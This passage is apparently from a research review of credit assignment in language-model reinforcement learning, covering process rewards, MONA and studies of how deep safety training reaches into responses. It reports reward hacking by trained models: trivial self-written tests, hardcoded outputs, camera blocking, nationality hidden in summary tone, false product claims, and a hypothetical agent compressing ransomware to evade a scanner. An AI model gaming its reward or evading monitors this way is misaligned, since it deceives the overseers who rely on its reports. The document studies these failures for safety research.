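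The prover must not be too strong either. Suppose a step raises the model's own chance of success from 20% to 40%. For a prover that takes the best of four attempts, the chance rises from 59% to 87%, a larger change that is easier to detect. A prover that takes the best of 32 succeeds more than 99.9% of the time both before and after the step, so its chance barely changes. Rewarding a strong prover's chance of success directly, instead of the change in it, led to another form of gaming. That chance is high after any harmless step, so the trained models merely rephrased the question.

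Setlur and colleagues used suitable provers to train models of 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Accuracy was more than 7 points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples. The smaller prover worked best for both models, although they soon surpassed it during training. The tests measured only final answers, so it is unclear whether the steps became more correct. The results are good evidence that step scores reflecting later outcomes can speed up learning. But the outcome-only models were trained without truncation, so the gain came from a more informative signal rather than from extending the reward to earlier steps.

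A step's credit depends on more than the choice of prover. Zhang's survey of 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 defines this credit as the difference in average reward between the step and an alternative, when both start from the same state and continue under the same rules. Changing the alternative or the model that continues the work changes the credit. Zhang therefore treats PRMs and critics as stand-ins for this credit unless someone has checked them against restarts from the same state. Of the 42 papers the survey examines in detail, 32 propose ways to cope with the difficulty of verifying single steps.

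### The case for outcome rewards

A checkable final answer avoids most of these choices. A program can compare a number with the answer key or run a set of tests, and the standard stays the same as the model's writing changes. Uniform credit is noisy, as the experiments with GRPO and resets showed, but the final reward includes the effects of every step. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists. They also expect it to encourage sound reasoning more in mathematics than in other fields, because mistakes in mathematical reasoning usually make the final answer wrong.

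Results from large-scale training support outcome rewards. Zhang credits them with the long chains of reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, two early reasoning models. Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek's researchers listed process reward models (PRMs) among their unsuccessful attempts. The later results on the 14-billion-parameter model also favour outcome rewards, and Cheng and colleagues needed some final-answer rewards to keep their own PRM in check.

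Even rewarding checked answers can fail. In another of Cheng and colleagues' runs, with the step scores doubled, the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. The checker therefore accepted them, and the PRM did not penalize them because its training data contained no such repetition. Accuracy collapsed within five updates. Using a filter to give these responses no reward helped little, because the model began to repeat itself in ways the filter missed.

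## Experiments that shorten the horizon to prevent reward hacking

Researchers usually accept the bias of a short horizon to save memory or reduce noise. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduce that bias on purpose, because it may be safer for early steps not to learn from a final reward that the model can game. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains each step only on its own reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later.

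Overseers usually fix reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, which fails when they can't recognise the hack. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to earn money by emailing ransomware. If a scanner lowers the reward whenever it finds malicious code, ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, an overseer judges each action in advance and sees no benefit in compressing the code, so the agent has no incentive to learn to do it.

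### Hacks that need more than one step

A step here ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. For a language model, a step is usually a whole turn, and every token in the turn still shares the turn's credit.

In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action earns a high reward, such as a chatbot agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. In *multi-step reward hacking*, an undesired strategy earns a high total reward over several steps, at least two of which are necessary but not enough on their own. For example, a student who sets an easy exam and then takes it hacks in two steps, because setting the exam earns nothing until the student takes it.

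Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ to maximize its own reward plus all later ones:

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right],$$

where γ is the discount factor. MONA replaces the sum with an approval score:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Every step is still trained, but its update doesn't include later rewards. The program cuts each recorded trajectory into one-step episodes, adds the approval $r^A$, and runs a normal policy-gradient update.

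Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what each objective gives an agent an incentive to control. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each action, state or reward to whatever it directly affects. When choosing an action, the agent has a control incentive over something if a path of arrows runs from the action, through that thing, to a reward used to train that action. Under the ordinary objective, such paths run through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, the paths end at the immediate reward and the approval, so the agent has an incentive to control those two and the immediate result of its action, but no later state or reward.

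The approval is still on that list, so an agent can gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. The theorem also treats each action as a separate decision, so it does not account for shared weights, which let training on a later turn change behaviour on earlier turns.

### A model that writes its own tests

The main experiment trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on short Python problems. Each episode has two turns:

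1. The model writes ten tests, each with an input and the output that correct code should produce. A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash gives a test 1 point if the input is valid and the output correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. It ignores whether the tests cover different cases. The average counts for a tenth as much as the reward for the code.
2. The model sees the problem and its own tests, and writes the code. Its reward is the share of those tests that the code passes, minus 0.002 for every character of code.

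Gemini could already solve such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues prompted it to act as a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution. This left room for improvement, but they think it may also have affected what the model explored.

The following example, with invented but plausible scores, shows how the two methods credit the first turn.

| | Varied tests | Ten copies of one trivial test |
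|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of tests passed | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Length penalty | −0.4 (200 characters) | −0.1 (50 characters) |
| Credit for the tests, ordinary training | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Credit for the tests, MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training strongly favours the trivial tests, while MONA neither favours nor discourages them. The two methods use the same rewards and differ only in whether the second turn's reward reaches the first turn.

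Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds. Ordinary training reached a higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on high-quality tests kept out of training.

After 300 to 400 updates, both models wrote better code than at the start, but the ordinary one already wrote narrower tests. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letters of each word, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences. By about 500 updates, the ordinary model typically repeated one trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA model's code called Python's sorting function.

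MONA did not reward varied tests either, since the grader ignored coverage. The variety probably came from the original model, and MONA's training did not discourage it. In this experiment, cutting off the later reward helped because it left an acceptable early behaviour mostly unchanged. If the original model had tended to write trivial tests, the same rewards would have done little to change that.

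### A camera in a small grid

Two turns are too few to vary the horizon, so Farquhar and colleagues also built a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every move. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, so the intended solution uses one box. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

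The agent in the main version is a table of values instead of a neural network, which allows exact control of the horizon. The program simulates an overseer by working out the intended solution and giving each move the score this solution would earn from the resulting position. Random noise then makes the overseer less reliable.

With perfect approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead behaved as intended, and hacking became more likely as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, the one-step agent often failed the task. This is probably because moving one square closer to the solution usually changes the true value by only about 0.01, so modest noise can hide the right move. A longer horizon restored good performance, and even with large noise, some horizons were long enough for the task but too short for the hack.

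Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task. It still avoided the hack better than an agent with very noisy approval, so a bad overseer can make reward hacking more likely than having no overseer would.

In a variant where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, longer horizons were safe because the hack took longer. But a designer who has never seen the hack can't know how long it takes, and would have to choose a short horizon to be cautious.

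MONA also removed an existing hack. Farquhar and colleagues began with a neural network that always blocked the camera, and MONA training replaced this with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. MONA's benefit therefore does not depend on keeping the agent from discovering the hack. Unlike with the test-writing grader, the approval reward here was higher for the right behaviour at every move.

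There is little independent evidence that MONA prevents reward hacking. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reran the table-based version and checked the published results for neural networks, but did not repeat the full training behind them. In those results, agents given ordinary training hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while agents trained with MONA never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

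Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples to predict intended and hacked behaviour. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. An agent that fails nearly every task has little chance to hack, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

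### How the later reward can return

One obvious way to get approval scores is to have another model finish the task and score the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in an experiment where a model summarizes a loan application and then decides from the summary alone. The outcome reward was higher for decisions based on the applicant's nationality, which the summary was not supposed to reveal. Multi-step hacking returned when approval was based on a frozen model's decisions. The trained model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to the signal.

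MONA had removed the later reward from the first turn's objective, but the approval now reintroduced it. A summary received more approval if it steered the frozen model towards the rewarded decision, whether or not anyone understood why it worked.

Another of the paper's theorems leads to the same conclusion. It states that MONA finds a policy with the highest total reward if the approval equals the reward that the best possible policy would go on to collect. Farquhar and colleagues present this as proof that a short horizon need not limit performance. But if that policy is a hack, the theorem implies that MONA will learn it.

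A critic creates the same problem, even in PPO with λ = 0, which looks as short-sighted as MONA. The critic is trained to predict final rewards, so it will learn to assign high value to the first half of a hack that earns reward.

Farquhar and colleagues rank possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe. The ranking is mostly conjecture, since they tested only a few of the options.

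| Source of approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how well they could finish the task after this action | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Excludes benefits the overseer can't foresee |
| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | Forecasters may expect a hack to pay without saying that it is one |
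| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The action may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The AI finishes the task in a simulation | Incentives close to those of ordinary training |
| The real outcome determines the approval | Same as ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be the right choice in many cases, and their main experiments used approval of that kind.

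### The case for showing overseers the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recommend nearly the opposite in *RLHS*. They trained a shopping assistant on ratings from a larger language model playing a customer. When the customer rated each conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to the customer fell below zero. The assistant had learned to make false claims, for example that a television had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. When the customer saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the conversation, satisfaction and real benefit both rose.

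The false claim is a single-step hack because it earns approval in the same turn. MONA would not prevent it, and approval based on predictions could even encourage it.

The two results conflict less than the recommendations do. In the shop, the assistant could influence the customer's expectations but not the television's resolution, and the outcome score measured what the customer wanted. In the loan experiment, the outcome score rewarded the wrong decision. Whether observed outcomes help or do harm depends on whether they are more trustworthy than the overseer's forecast. Farquhar and colleagues expect outcome measures to become less trustworthy as AI systems become more capable, so they would keep the forecasts and use other methods against single-step hacks.

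### What short-sighted training does not prevent

The test-writing task also allows a single-step hack, in which the model uses the second turn to write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect.

A short horizon does not prevent reward hacks that can be carried out within it. Image models trained only on late steps could still raise their scores with garish colours and overly smooth surfaces. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a related failure in text versions of simple grid tasks. Training widened the gap between the visible reward and a hidden safety score because the models settled on locally rewarding strategies before finding safer ones. Finer credit assignment did not solve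 the problem.

Multi-step hacks can also survive MONA. An agent might take the first step of a hack because it looks useful for another reason, then find the remaining steps within its horizon. A model might also have acquired goals or a character from other training, and pursue a plan across turns even if MONA does not reinforce it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step hacks.

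A learner set to count only its current reward can still act as if it valued later reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a game in which defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point at the next step. A learner that counts only its current reward should defect, and simple policy-gradient learners almost always did. But in three of five runs of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, the learner cooperated about 80–90% of the time, although its discount factor was 0. The learner usually repeated its previous action, so its estimates partly credited cooperating now with the benefit of cooperating a step earlier.

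Cooperation also spread when a second program periodically replaced the worst learners with copies of the best. Each learner still trained only on its current reward, but selection between learners favoured those that did well over time. MONA's language-model experiments used policy gradients, the type of training that passed the test. But a developer who trained several MONA models and kept the one with the highest total reward would be adding similar selection.

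### The cost in capability

MONA needs an overseer who can judge how useful an action is before seeing its results, which gets harder as plans become more novel. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who had to approve the move in advance would probably have discouraged it.

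The short horizon alone does not make an approval function safe. Any approval function $M(s,a)$ can be rewritten as an ordinary reward,

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. An agent that maximizes the discounted sum of $R$ makes the same choices as a short-sighted agent that maximizes $M$, because the later terms cancel. If the overseer approves of the steps of a harmful plan, both agents will learn it. MONA's protection comes from keeping rewards that nobody foresaw out of $M$, and this also excludes good strategies that nobody foresaw.

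The loss in performance need not be large. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert would collect by taking over after the action, MONA does at least as well as the expert from every state. This is because MONA chooses the best next action before the imagined handover. It can therefore improve on imitation, and an AI system can also work faster and on a larger scale than the expert.

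The experiments give little evidence of how much a short horizon hurts performance on ordinary tasks. Farquhar and colleagues designed all three environments to contain a hack that earns high reward, which makes it easier for MONA to score higher on true quality. A better test would use tasks with a reliable final reward, where any loss in quality would come from the short horizon. The closest evidence is the chip-programming experiment of Baronio and colleagues, where crediting each turn only with its own score left useful early attempts unrewarded. They had no overseer to judge whether an attempt would help later, so their result applies to short-horizon training without approval, and good approval might recover some of the lost performance.

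Google DeepMind (2025) includes MONA in its safety research as a way to keep an AI system's long-term planning understandable to humans. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' hacks. They made an exception for cases where even rare disguised failures are unacceptable and developers do not trust their monitor to catch them all.

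## Measurements of trained language models: where in the response behaviour changed

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose which steps to train and then measured the result. They can also start with a finished language model, compare it with the model it was trained from, and look for the tokens where the two behave differently. This comparison is much finer-grained than the weight-switching test on image models.

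### Divergence at a single token

Both models read the same prompt $x$ and the same response up to token $t$, and each produces a probability for every possible next token $v$. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_t = \sum_v p_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose a response to a harmful request can begin in only two ways, with a refusal or with compliance. The base model gives the refusal a 10% chance and the tuned model gives it 95%. The divergence is

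$$0.95\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.10} + 0.05\,\ln\frac{0.05}{0.90} \approx 1.99.$$

If the base model gives the next word a 90% probability at a later position and the tuned model gives it 92%, the divergence there is about 0.002, roughly 800 times smaller. Averaging the divergence at each position over many responses shows where the models differ.

The per-token divergence profile depends on the text used to measure it. On text generated by the tuned model, the average per-token divergences add up to the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses, which many training methods penalize. On other text, they show how much the models would differ in situations that the tuned model may rarely reach. In either case, the profile shows where behaviour differs but does not show how training assigned credit.

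### Safety training and the first few tokens

Safety alignment is training a chat model to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers written by another model, and measured how far each chat model's next-token probabilities diverged from its base model's along those answers. In both families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. They call this *shallow safety alignment* because training mainly changed how a response begins.

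Behaviour changed most at the early tokens, whereas late-only training applies its updates to the end of the response. Truncation can't explain this early peak. Chat models usually go through supervised fine-tuning and then training on human preferences, and both provide a signal at every token. Shortening the reach of a final reward would also have weakened the signal most at the early tokens.

Base models give far fewer harmful responses when the response starts with a refusal, so a model can learn to refuse by changing little more than its opening words. This helps to explain the profile. The Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful test instructions. When Qi and colleagues gave the Llama base model a refusal opening, its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the opening. For the Gemma base model, the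 rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%.

The proposed remedy is to train the model on examples that contain a harmful instruction, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer and then a refusal, so that it learns to write the refusal from that point. $k$ is 0 half the time and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. After fine-tuning on 256 such examples, mixed with ordinary instructions and the model's original answers to them, the Llama chat model's divergence at later tokens of harmful answers was much higher. Its win rate against a reference model in a general test of answer quality fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

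### Why the opening changed most

Qi and colleagues attribute the early peak to gaps in what training covers. People don't naturally write a harmful opening followed by a refusal, so supervised training lacks such examples. Reinforcement learning scores responses the model writes itself, so once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it gets little training on what to do after a compliant opening.

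Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, develop the idea that the base model can already finish a refusal once it has begun. In supervised training, the correct token's score receives a signal of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. A token at 99% gets a signal of 0.01, while an opening token at 10% gets 0.9. Their theorem assumes that, after some point in the response, the base model gives each token a probability above $1-\epsilon$ for a small $\epsilon$. Later tokens then contribute little to the gradient, and their probabilities stay close to the base model's.

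The theorem assumes that later tokens are nearly certain, but the measurements by Lyu and colleagues don't satisfy that assumption. For two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening and levelled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would do equally well. That supports the claim that the base model will continue the refusal in some form, but it doesn't make the gradient small. A token at 50% still gets more than half the signal of one at 10%, and a refusal may have hundreds of later tokens. The sensitivity of a probability to its own score is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 0.5. The average could also hide a mixture of near-certain and unlikely tokens, and the theorem would then apply only to the near-certain ones. The theorem also assumes a limit on how far the weights move in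 total, so it covers only fairly light training.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, starts from the reward instead. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first $t$ tokens. The contribution of token $t$ to the average policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

If the first $k$ tokens settle whether the response is harmful, no later choice changes $h_t$, so the covariance is zero and the later tokens add nothing to the average gradient. If the opening mostly settles it, the gradient at a later token is at most proportional to the square root of the variance in harm that the token accounts for. Suppose half of all responses are harmful, and the first token moves the chance of harm to either 5% or 95%. That token accounts for 81% of the variance (0.45² out of 0.25),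 which leaves 19% for all the later tokens.

This result also follows from its premise, and it agrees with the earlier finding that a token's true advantage is the change it makes in the expected reward. But the premise is a claim about a particular model's behaviour. If the model sometimes starts to comply and then refuses, later tokens still affect the harm and receive a gradient.

Young's zero-gradient result does not imply the broader conclusion that standard objectives cannot produce safe behaviour deep in a response, because all token positions share the same weights. Young accepts in an appendix that updates from early tokens can also shift later predictions, but dismisses those shifts as irrelevant to safety because they do not correlate with expected harm. Under the proof's premise, expected harm is constant at those later positions, so nothing could correlate with it. The proof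 therefore does not show whether the shifts make the model more likely to abandon a harmful answer. Young proposes measuring this, and acknowledges that the result describes which positions contribute to the gradient, not where behaviour changes.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, that any loss summed over a sequence favours early positions. They say that early tokens have shorter chains of dependency, and that later losses also train the parts of the computation that handle early tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B they found a divergence of about 1.8 early in the response and about 0.5 later, which fits their claim but also the other explanations.

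The argument about chain length would suit recurrent networks better than these models, which are transformers. In a transformer, the gradient from the loss at any token passes back through the same number of layers, and attention links that token directly to every earlier one. Later losses do train how the network represents early text, but in ways that improve the later predictions. This training has no particular tendency to change which early tokens the model chooses.

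Several measurements also contradict the general claim. Qi and colleagues' remedy used an ordinary loss summed over tokens and still raised the divergence deep into harmful answers. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports high divergence throughout responses to safety prompts and low divergence on general ones. *A2D* (2025) measures language models that fill in masked text in no fixed order. Their divergence was highest at the first decoding steps, which a left-to-right chain of dependencies can't explain.

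The preference data may also contribute. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues) finds that the features that distinguish a preferred response from a rejected one often lie in the early tokens. A model trained on such pairs could change mostly at the start of its responses even if the training method treated every position alike.

Coverage of situations is the best supported of these explanations, since changing the examples changed the profile. But the remedy doesn't clearly favour it over the arguments of Lyu and Young. Both theories predict a strong gradient for the new examples, because a refusal is unlikely after a harmful opening and writing one there changes the harm.

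### Moving the peak to a decision

If training changes the tokens that settle the outcome, the peak in behaviour change should move when the decision is moved. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models write an assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then a reply. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on conversations known in advance to be harmful or harmless. In one version, the reward depended only on whether the decision was right and a reply followed.

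With the prompt alone, Llama responded safely in 66.3% of cases on average across five tests, and training raised this to 90.4%. Qwen's average rose from 71.8% to 93.4%. Both models also refused more harmless requests, and Llama's rate of such refusals rose from 8.0% to 20.4% on one test.

Ma and colleagues compared the trained models with untrained ones given the same prompt. They measured the divergence along replies that the base model had written without the special prompt, so the text contained no assessment or decision. The divergence was spread over the positions where the assessment normally appears in the trained model's own responses, peaked near the usual position of the decision, and then gradually disappeared. The peak therefore matches the decision only in token position, and the models were not choosing between "comply" and "refuse" there.

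By overwriting the decision, Ma and colleagues got more direct evidence that it controls the reply. When they forced a decision to refuse, even the untrained models always replied safely. But after a forced decision to comply, the trained models still gave safe replies far more often than the untrained ones, so training had also changed the reply stage. The profile had shown almost no divergence there, so low divergence on one set of texts doesn't rule out a large change in another situation.

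They also tried masking every token of the reply, so only the assessment and decision received a gradient. The model remained robust and its answers were as good as before, but it refused somewhat more harmless requests. Like methods that train only the beginning of a response, this version affected later text through earlier choices.

### What reinforcement learning on reasoning changes

Safety training has an obvious turning point at the start of the response, but a long mathematical solution may have many. The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. One used DAPO, and the other used SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe that keeps the model closer to its starting point. The team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two models symmetrically and can't exceed about 0.69. (The refusal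 example above would score 0.43.)

In the trained models' own solutions to AIME problems, more than 83% of positions had almost no divergence after DAPO, and more than 98% after SimpleRL. Average divergence was highest near the beginning, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. The team links the early peak to the choice of approach and the late rise to formatting and stopping. Individual solutions varied a lot, with isolated spikes throughout.

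Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions and raised the divergence across the whole response, though the divergence was still highest near the start. This is further evidence against the claim that a loss summed over tokens leaves later positions mostly unchanged.

To test whether the few divergent positions mattered, the team had one model write the solution but took the next token from the other wherever the two diverged strongly.

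| Model writing the solution | Source of the swapped tokens | Tokens changed per solution | AIME 2024 accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

A small share of the tokens therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement. At these positions, the trained model's most probable token was already among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time after DAPO and more than 90% after SimpleRL.

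The team also limited the number of swaps, starting from the beginning of each solution. The first few swaps changed accuracy, but accuracy kept rising or falling steadily as they allowed more, so the improvement was not confined to the opening.

Other studies found a larger role for the opening. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) measured divergence on 500 competition problems, along text from both the base and the trained models. In both kinds of text, divergence was largest at the opening and dropped sharply afterwards. Reinforcement learning had made certain two-token openings more likely, and for Qwen3-14B it added little to the accuracy the base model reached when given such an opening. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) had the base model continue from openings written by a simplified version of the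 trained model. The results suggested that most of the gain arose early in the solution, where the problem is set up and a strategy is chosen.

These findings are consistent with the swap test, since a good opening can greatly raise accuracy without accounting for all of the gain. How much the opening contributes probably depends on whether the base model can already carry out the right approach once it has started.

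### Position and uncertainty

Position in the response can be a poor guide to which tokens changed, even when the average change peaks early. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) labelled the 10% of positions with the largest divergence and tried to predict them from the base model alone. The score was the chance that a predictor ranks a random high-divergence position above a random other position, so guessing gives 0.5. Measures of the base model's confidence scored up to 0.98, while position in the response scored 0.53 to 0.57.

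Both results can be true at once. Suppose 200 positions changed a lot in a 2,000-token response, including all of the first 20, with the other 180 scattered evenly over the rest. The profile would have a sharp peak at the start, but ranking positions by how early they come would score only 0.55.

The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) attributes the success of reinforcement learning on reasoning to a minority of high-entropy tokens, where a solution can fork. The Qwen Pilot Team found this pattern most clearly with SimpleRL. DAPO also changed many predictions that the base model had been confident about, so the pattern depends partly on how far the training method lets the model move away from the base model.

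*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that entropy can also mislead, because a position with one clear favourite can still have high entropy if there is a long tail of unlikely tokens. For example, a favourite at 70% with 300 alternatives at 0.1% each has an entropy of about 2.3, while an even choice between two tokens has only 0.69. The paper's method instead sets each token's credit according to how close the two leading candidates are. On six mathematics tests, it beat GRPO by an average of 6.55 points with a 2-billion-parameter model and 4.75 points with a 4-billion-parameter one.

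In *ReMiT* (2026), the trained model's largest advantages in predicting text came at connectives such as "Therefore", structural markers and verbs that introduce a logical step. But the Qwen Pilot Team found that the same word could have high divergence in one context and almost none in another. A word may also seem important only because it tends to appear at the start of a response. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the average divergence at the positions where each word occurs. If a word's divergence averages 1.2 at positions where the overall average is 1.0, only 0.2 is specific to the word.

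### From a profile to its cause

The positions where changes most affect the answer may not be the best ones to focus training on. In *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025), replacing early tokens affected the accuracy of the final answer much more than replacing late ones, yet giving extra reward to later tokens trained a better model than favouring early ones or treating all positions alike. Favouring later tokens also produced longer responses, averaging 1,146 tokens instead of 904, which may explain part of the benefit.

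Inferring the credit rule from a profile of where behaviour changed is just as unreliable. SimpleRL used GRPO, which credits all positions equally, yet nearly all positions stayed almost unchanged. Setlur and colleagues masked the openings of solutions, and the model still learned to write better openings. In the two-step generator with a helpful shared weight, full training and last-step training ended at the same weight, so no measurement of the finished model could distinguish the two methods.

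Isolating the effect of the horizon would require training copies of one model with the same data and reward but different horizons, then comparing them on the same texts. The Qwen Pilot Team made a similar comparison for another setting, the limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a limit of 28% changed more positions than a limit of 20%, but the 20% limit produced a higher average divergence at the beginning of the response. A setting that treats every position alike can therefore still affect how divergence is distributed across the response.
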